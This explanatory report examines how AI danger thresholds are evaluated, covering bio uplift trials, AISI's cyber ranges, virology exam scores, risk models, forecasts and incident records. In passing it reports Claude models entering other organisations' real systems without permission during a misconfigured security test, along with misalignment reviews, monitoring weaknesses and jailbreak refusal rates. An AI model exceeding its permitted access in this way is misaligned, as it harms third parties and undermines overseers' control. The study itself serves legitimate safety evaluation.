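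Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the biological tests that AI companies were using and didn't find strong evidence that AI lets amateurs develop weapons. It still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and couldn't show much more.

Older trials had found smaller effects. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that RAND compared 15 teams using models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, found slight improvements that could have been due to chance. Both trials are out of date, because nobody planning an attack would choose those models today.

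### From novices to experts

Anthropic's newer trials mostly involve people with doctorates. According to a review published by MCNAIR, this is because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training use known weapons, so the open question is whether a model can replace scarce experts.

Anthropic reported a trial from early 2026 in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the document released with the model. Biologists with no weapons background had 16 hours to write out a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used the new model averaged significantly fewer failures (4.3) than the six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

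The 10 people who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is worse than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have been less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 group had three, and with ten people in a group, luck can easily change the average by one failure.

A second trial, in which ten biologists tried to construct a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, used a different kind of threshold. A single plan would have counted as a notable result if graders thought it owed a lot to the model and was likely to work. No plan qualified. This threshold suits catastrophes better than an average does, because one capable attacker is enough to cause one. But when none of ten people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

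For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran an exercise in protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with someone skilled in using AI. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic described this as its strongest sign that a model might replace scarce expertise.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five if graders had ranked the six teams at random. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had the model, so neither exercise shows how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it.

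Anthropic tried to fill that gap with people's estimates. Teams in the first exercise finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In the second, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. These estimates may well be right, but a trial of software developers shows why they need checking.

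### Developers who felt faster than they were

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. Developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Each developer therefore worked both with and without AI, so the differences between people that make small trials noisy had less effect on the comparison.

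In a trial summarized in *IACDM* (2026), a paper on programming with AI, sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

Developers' reports of time saved are less reliable than volunteers' reports of pain, because developers have to guess how long the same job would have taken without AI. A volunteer can hardly be mistaken about feeling pain, so the pain experiments can use the report itself as the measurement.

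The slowdown estimate is out of date, and it was uncertain at the time, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). It estimated that 47 new recruits were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR doesn't trust these numbers either, and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined did not submit some tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed many of the tasks in which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

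A survey is easier to run but has the original problem. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI had sped up their work, the median answer was three times. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest change in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

Biological trials may soon have the same difficulty. Once people rely on AI for most kinds of thinking, a control group without AI will no longer resemble any real attacker, and the volunteers willing to join it will be unusual.

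### Rare attackers, stand-in tasks and old models

Suppose one person in a hundred could carry out an attack with a model's help. A group of ten would have about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 77, the size of Active Site's AI group, would have about a 54% chance. Researchers would need to give about 300 people AI access for a 95% chance of including at least one. Real attackers also choose themselves, so they may have more training than a student volunteer and months to spend, and they can keep going after a failure that would make a paid participant quit. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case.

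The choice of stand-in task can greatly change the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval from the laboratory trial ends at almost exactly 2.63. Both results may be correct, since answering a question about an experiment is different from doing the experiment.

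Neither task reproduces a real attempt. Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Active Site's trial included hands-on work, but it provided the laboratory and supplies, and participants practised the stages separately. Those simplifications could make novices look more capable than they are, while the eight-week deadline could make them look less capable.

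A trial can also go out of date before it ends. Two newer models came out during Active Site's trial, and the researchers gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on the 28th day of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, so participants in that group didn't all do the same task with the same models. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Delay matters much less in robotics, because the skin on workers' hands has not become tougher or more sensitive since the Mainz team took its measurements.

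### Who bears the risk

The Mainz volunteers risked a bruise and could stop the plunger at any moment. In an uplift trial, the main risk is to people who never agreed to take part, because participants might learn something dangerous and a detailed paper could help an attacker.

An ethics board approved Active Site's trial, and participants gave written consent and had safety training. A separate advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the danger of publishing the paper before authorising it. The trial's two funders each had a representative on the advisory board. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic helped sponsor the work. A company with an interest in the result was therefore indirectly paying for the trial, much as the German insurers paid for the pain research. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering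 their plans, having an independent statistician assign participants to groups at random, and writing the analysis code before they knew who was in which group.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Anthropic doesn't publish the details of the attacks it worries about most, because this might encourage someone to try them. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a stand-in task resembles the attack. By contrast, a critic of the Mainz experiment could copy the plunger and repeat the test, as the Magdeburg team did.

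### Judging a threshold or setting one

ISO's committee had pain measurements when it chose its pressure limits, whereas AI developers have set thresholds first and run trials afterward. Anthropic had already defined its ASL-3 threshold in words when it used the trial of Opus 4 to help judge whether the model had crossed it. None of the trials described here determined where a threshold should be.

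Gupta and colleagues at Amazon came closest to a principled set of numbers. They recruited 527 people with limited training to write attack plans in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. One group had an unreleased model from the start, and another had only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Each group had 35 to 49 people per area, and experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

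The researchers decided in advance to count the model's help as material if it improved any grade by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Its help met these criteria only for radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer met the criteria when the test was repeated.

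Setting the rule in advance is good practice, but a threshold of ten percentage points has odd consequences. If AI raised a plan's estimated chance of success from 5% to 14%, the nine-point gain would not count, even though the chance had grown 2.8 times. A rise from 50% to 60% would count. Anthropic's ratio would reverse both results. Amazon's criterion is also impossible to meet when estimates are low. For the biological plans written with AI, the lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%, so AI could not have added ten points even if the estimate without it was zero.

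Amazon chose some of its other cut-offs in discussion with experts, but it based one on data, comparing the graded chance of success with the success rate of real past attempts. Unlike in the other trials, this links a threshold to actual harm, although the link comes from records of attacks and not from the trial. It also depends on experts guessing correctly whether a plan would work, because testing one would be unethical.

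To set a threshold from trials alone, researchers would have to test increasingly capable models on the same task and look for a level at which people's results changed sharply. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, a very short series of this kind, the average score was 25% with the internet, about 43% with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 63% with Claude Opus 4. The two increases are nearly equal, so the scores give no reason to set the threshold at 70%.

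## Tests of AI models as stand-ins for harm

Uplift trials take months and need volunteers, so developers and government institutes mostly test the model on its own. They give it exam questions or a computer task and infer from the score how dangerous it could be. Robot engineers similarly use speed as a proxy for pain, but they can use an instrument to measure how much force a given speed produces. AI evaluators can measure a score precisely, but they have few measurements of how a higher score changes what an attacker can do, or how much damage would follow.

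A test result is stronger evidence about real harm when the test resembles the harmful act. Attacking a simulated network that runs the same software as a real one is much like a real attack, but answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one.

### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used to rely on "capture the flag" challenges, which are self-contained security puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulations of whole networks.

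The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Each model's only goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it received no human help.

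AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took the five hours reported in the headlines and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long.

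Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The network had automated protection but no security staff, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models still had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker with a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

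Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI did not try giving them a human guide or a bigger budget. The network was also small, without cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of what the models can do on an unmonitored network. Real companies could still face less danger than the result suggests, because their security staff might stop an attack that always works when nobody is watching.

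Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% (at 95% confidence), but only on this network. Similarly, pressing one Mainz volunteer twelve times would have given a reliable pain threshold for that person without showing how much thresholds vary between people.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical in cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to be able to exploit unknown flaws in many real systems, which a single simulated network can't test. Another is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a "hardened" target from only a high-level goal. AISI's result supports this second route, but someone still has to judge whether a network without defenders is hardened enough to count.

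The rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, not what a customer can get it to do. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse still matter because an attacker can keep trying.

### A virology exam

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions cover practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment has failed, and leave out overtly hazardous material. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's description of the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

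Scores have risen steadily. TakeoverBench lists 44% for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52% for GPT-5.5, which beat every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model.

The newest scores come from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection compares its model Beam with 12 others whose weights anyone can download. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, Beam scored 52%, and human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection used only the 107 questions without images from a revised version of the test, so these figures aren't directly comparable with SecureBio's.

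The scoring rule exaggerates the gap between models and experts. Each question in the revised test lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Suppose that every question has six statements and that someone judges each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Their score is then

$$\text{score} = p^6$$

A score of 21.1% means judging 77% of statements correctly, and a score of 56.4% means judging 91% correctly. The model leads by a factor of 2.7 in score and 1.2 in the share of statements judged correctly. Neither figure measures how much more a person could do with the model's help.

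There is little evidence that scores predict practical ability. According to the summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher, the team checked AI-written protocols in real laboratories and confirmed that the capabilities carry over to practice. This is evidence that the models' advice can be sound, but a beginner could still fail with a sound protocol, and Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that many do. When that trial began, leading models already scored above 40% on the VCT, about twice the experts' score, but novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it.

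Reflection ran its own small trial, in which twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two models had almost the same VCT score (52% and 50.5%). Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

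Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group without AI and one success in ten is high enough to be a concern in a threat assessment. It does show that a model can score far above experts on the exam while most novices who use it still end up with nothing usable.

The exam doesn't predict the model's results on other tests very well either. Among the 13 models, Beam came first on a test about dangerous human pathogens, third on the VCT, and eighth on two tests of general and advanced biology. It came eleventh on two computer-based DNA design tasks, which require the model to do more than answer questions.

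### When a test becomes too easy

A test saturates when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Zero Energy saturated the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The success rate doesn't separate the two Astra models, but time and cost still do, since the newer one needed about a third of the hours.

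A perfect score can also overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have met some of the older ones in training. In either case, the 100% did not mean that the model could exploit any flaw.

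SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that two models made no mistakes in any run of a task that involved programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio describes its three tasks as "proxy steps" that cover only a small part of the path to an attack, so a perfect score on one leaves most of that path untested.

Models can still score higher on the VCT, but comparing them with experts no longer distinguishes the best ones, because a model that beats every expert who took the test can't rank any higher. This is a problem for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. The test can show that a model's knowledge exceeds that of the experts SecureBio recruited, but not whether it matches that of the few hundred people Anthropic has in mind.

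### The same model with a different score

Small details of a test can change the result. Reflection's evaluators found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the marking software treat correct answers as missing. They changed the software to ignore the sign. Without this fix, the test would have understated those models' capabilities.

Refusals cause a bigger distortion. On SecureBio's test of advanced biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and got 57.2% of the rest right. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 48%, which puts it behind GPT-5.5 at 53.2% instead of ahead. Counting refusals as wrong makes sense for measuring what the public can get from a model, but not for measuring what thieves could get from it by removing its safety training. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without that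 training, and it set a record on a DNA design task that the normal version refused to do.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In an earlier AISI range called The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate were 30%, an attacker with three attempts would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

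*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model solved that range in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement may be real, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

Developers also use different model settings for different tests. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to find the limit of what it can do. It runs its safety tests at the lowest setting, because most people use the model that way. Each choice makes sense, but the safety tests don't measure how safely the model behaves when it is most capable.

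### Different evaluators, different pictures

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security problems, also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). In AISI's range, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored zero. Astra did better in both evaluations, but they give very different impressions of how much better it is.

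Both can be right, because a model must get every step right to reach the range's single final goal. Suppose an attack takes ten steps. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 60% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from under 1% to about 60%. On a set of separate challenges, the same improvement would appear as a moderate gain. The range better shows when a model becomes able to finish an attack, while the separate challenges give earlier warning that this is getting closer.

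Reports that one model has overtaken another often rest on differences too small to matter. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) compares GPT 5.5's score of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level puzzles with Mythos's 68.6%. AISI said the gap was within the margin of error.

Companies disagree most sharply over what a score means. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores about 54% on the VCT, as High capability in biology and requires safeguards. Reflection rates Beam, which scores 52% on the text-only version, as a "Limited" biological risk and lets anyone download it. This is partly because Sol is much stronger on the test of advanced biology, at 68% against Beam's 38%. The companies also use different criteria: OpenAI asks whether the model could amplify existing paths to severe harm, while Reflection asks whether it adds much to what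 comparable downloadable models already offer. By Reflection's standard, successive models could become steadily more dangerous while each one counted as a limited risk.

### Attempts at common standards

Evaluators began to address these differences in 2025 and 2026. The shared VCT and the STREAM reporting standard were early steps. SecureBio has opened a public dashboard with results for models from nine companies. It runs each test with the same configuration for every model and uses the dashboard to watch for saturation. SecureBio has also published its own rules for independent assessments, which build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In cybersecurity, AISI plans to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would allow the first direct comparison between companies on that range.

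Testing models under identical settings makes a comparison fairer, but it can understate what a model can do, because one model may need different tools or instructions from another to do its best. Evaluators should hold the settings fixed when ranking models, but try whatever settings an attacker might try when checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. ISO's test methods for robots similarly leave the tester to choose which contacts to test.

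### What would link a score to harm

A series of uplift trials with increasingly capable models could help to set a threshold. It would also provide the most direct evidence on whether test scores can stand in for harm. If people did better with each higher-scoring model, the score would be a reasonable proxy for how much help a model gives.

Nobody has published such a series for laboratory work, and it would be expensive. Active Site needed 153 people to compare one set of models with the internet. Even with five such trials, each of a different model, the correlation between score and success would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

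Testing is further along in cybersecurity, because evaluators can test models on real systems. Staff at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of their research platform. They found several real ones, including a serious, previously unnoticed fault in the institute's cloud systems. This is good evidence that the models' skills extend beyond simulations, although the staff's expertise contributed.

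The next version of Zero Energy will test separately how well models break in from outside and how well they move around once inside, which will remove the doubt caused by the setup error. Adding a security team that tries to stop the attack would do more to make the score reflect harm, since an attack has to last long enough to cause damage.

SecureBio, the main builder of biology tests for AI models, treats the link between test results and harm as unfinished work. Its *2025 in Review* lists a better understanding of how advances in AI "translate to actual risk" among the organisation's aims for 2026.

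## Risk models, expert forecasts and incident records

A risk model can quantify each step from a capability to a harm, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes such work on AI as "still in its infancy". According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers have often built scenarios and estimated probabilities separately. The research organisation SaferAI has combined the two for cyberattacks.

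### From an attacker to a sum of money

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. One of the nine is ransomware aimed at a small company. The attackers get in through software that faces the internet, steal the company's data, encrypt its own copies and demand payment. The model multiplies four factors:

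$$\text{expected damage per year} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups that attempt an attack, $A$ is the number of attempts each group makes per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack.

An attacker has to complete every step, so $P$ is itself a product:

$$P = P(s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1)\times\dots\times P(s_n\mid s_{n-1})$$

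Each term is the chance of completing a step once the previous one has worked. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access and moving from one machine to another.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors combine. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and an attack requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of success. About 7.8% of attempts succeed, or roughly 156 attacks a year. At $200,000 each, they cause $31 million in damage. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the damage more than doubles, to $67 million. If AI also increases the number of groups to 150, the damage reaches about $101 million. Although each change is modest, a test of one skill would miss most of the increase.

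### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor assuming that attackers get no real help from AI. They used figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each model. Nobody has good figures for how often each step works, because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

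To estimate how AI changes the factors, the team then used two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, experts imagined an AI model that could solve it and all easier ones, and estimated the factors for attackers with unrestricted access to that model.

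The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model has ten factors, with five tasks for each, so each expert made up to 50 estimates per round. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their disagreements in a workshop and estimated everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a common way of collecting expert judgment.

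The link between benchmark and factor is the weakest, because no experiment shows how many more ransomware groups will appear once a model can solve a given puzzle. The two benchmarks also don't test social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several of the scenarios depend on it.

The nine experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of expert, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's did, in some cases more than ten times larger. If the human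 estimates are more accurate, the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The team converted every expert's range into a probability distribution. For quantities, it used one whose average is

$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the distribution and $m$ is the best guess. Take an expert whose best guess is 100 groups, with a distribution running from 50 to 600. The average is 175, well above the best guess, because the true number could be much higher than 100 but not much lower. Simply multiplying everyone's best guesses would ignore this and understate the expected damage.

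A computer then repeats the calculation many times, drawing a value for each factor from its distribution. The spread of results from this Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the total is. Each repetition uses only one expert's distributions, because an expert who expects AI to attract many attackers may also expect it to make them more successful. Mixing experts within a repetition would let high and low estimates cancel out.

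The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the damage in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because Claude had described AI tools as a source of friction for skilled attackers. But some of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact of Claude's ranges, which tended to be narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI baseline. In the example above, narrowing the range to 50–150 cuts the average from 175 to 100, even though the best guess stays the same.

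Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and their estimates for "current" AI are out of date.

### Forecasting an epidemic

Ransomware attacks are common enough to give modellers some history to start from, but there is far less for biological attacks that kill many people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate directly the overall probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

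The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to an average of 1,200 extra deaths a year.

The experts may not have attributed the whole increase to that one ability. If AI beats virologists by early 2026, it is also progressing faster than they expected, so some of the extra risk may come from whatever else such models could do.

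Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. This error is a reason to distrust any threshold that relies on experts to say how much time is left, though it doesn't show that the participants' estimates of epidemic risk were too low.

Participants also expected safeguards to reduce the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if there were also protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate depends on the safeguards working in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's protection, which lasted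 until April 2026.

### What a laboratory trial did to the forecasts

The institute surveyed forecasters again around Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. A threshold based on the median would hide nearly all of that disagreement.

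This group estimated 0.3% after AI had matched the virologists, whereas the earlier experts had expected 1.5% if that happened. The comparison is loose, because the participants differed and the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, it looks as if people may give a test less weight once AI has passed it.

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate predictions of the trial's result. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters predicted 16%, and the actual figure was about 5%. The groups were small, so this isn't strong evidence against asking specialists.

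Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Opinions also moved closer together, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts by then, so the agreement may not reflect greater accuracy.

The most useful result for setting thresholds came from asking forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk. An uplift trial alone can't show how much an increase in laboratory success raises outbreak risk. Parry and colleagues put a number on that relationship, though it is only the forecasters' opinion.

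### An outside check on a company's claim

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. It bases this rating on eight claims, most of them stated in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers.

Words like these can hide large differences in probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, and a company calls each of them unlikely. If "unlikely" means 20%, the combined chance is 0.8%. If it means 5%, the combined chance is about 0.01%, which is 64 times lower. Two readers who interpret the word differently could therefore accept everything the company wrote and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

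In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked Anthropic's case on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

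An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model, so METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 doesn't apply to later ones. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI might automate research and development, had similar results. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating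 a key field. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again accepts that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had much more access for the November work, but its readers could not see most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She also points out that auditors have no settled methods to apply.

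### Counting incidents

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports, largely from the news, of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. These reports are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often people used the systems without trouble.

A company can search its own records for incidents, but the rate it finds still depends on what it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems without permission. All four happened in security tests from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected.

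Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first figure is closer to the risk when a model is attacking a network and might be online. The second is much lower mostly because so many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

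### When nothing has happened yet

For catastrophes, the count so far is zero, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without an event show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

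If each year counts as one trial, ruling out a yearly risk above 1.5% would take about 200 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out 0.3% would take about 1,000. The approximation is poor for very small $n$, but the exact formula shows that four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53%. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the evidence for a lower risk has to come from elsewhere. Those four years also can't settle the disagreement among forecasters, because four years without an epidemic would have a probability of 98.8% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 94.1% if it were 1.5%.

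Counting conversations instead of years makes $n$ enormous, but the trials are no longer independent. One misconfigured test can affect thousands of transcripts, and millions of harmless chats with ordinary users provide almost no evidence about a rare attacker. The models also keep changing, so a clean record for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

Missed events loosen the bound further. If a search catches only a share $d$ of the events, the bound becomes $3/(nd)$, so the bound doubles if the search catches only half.

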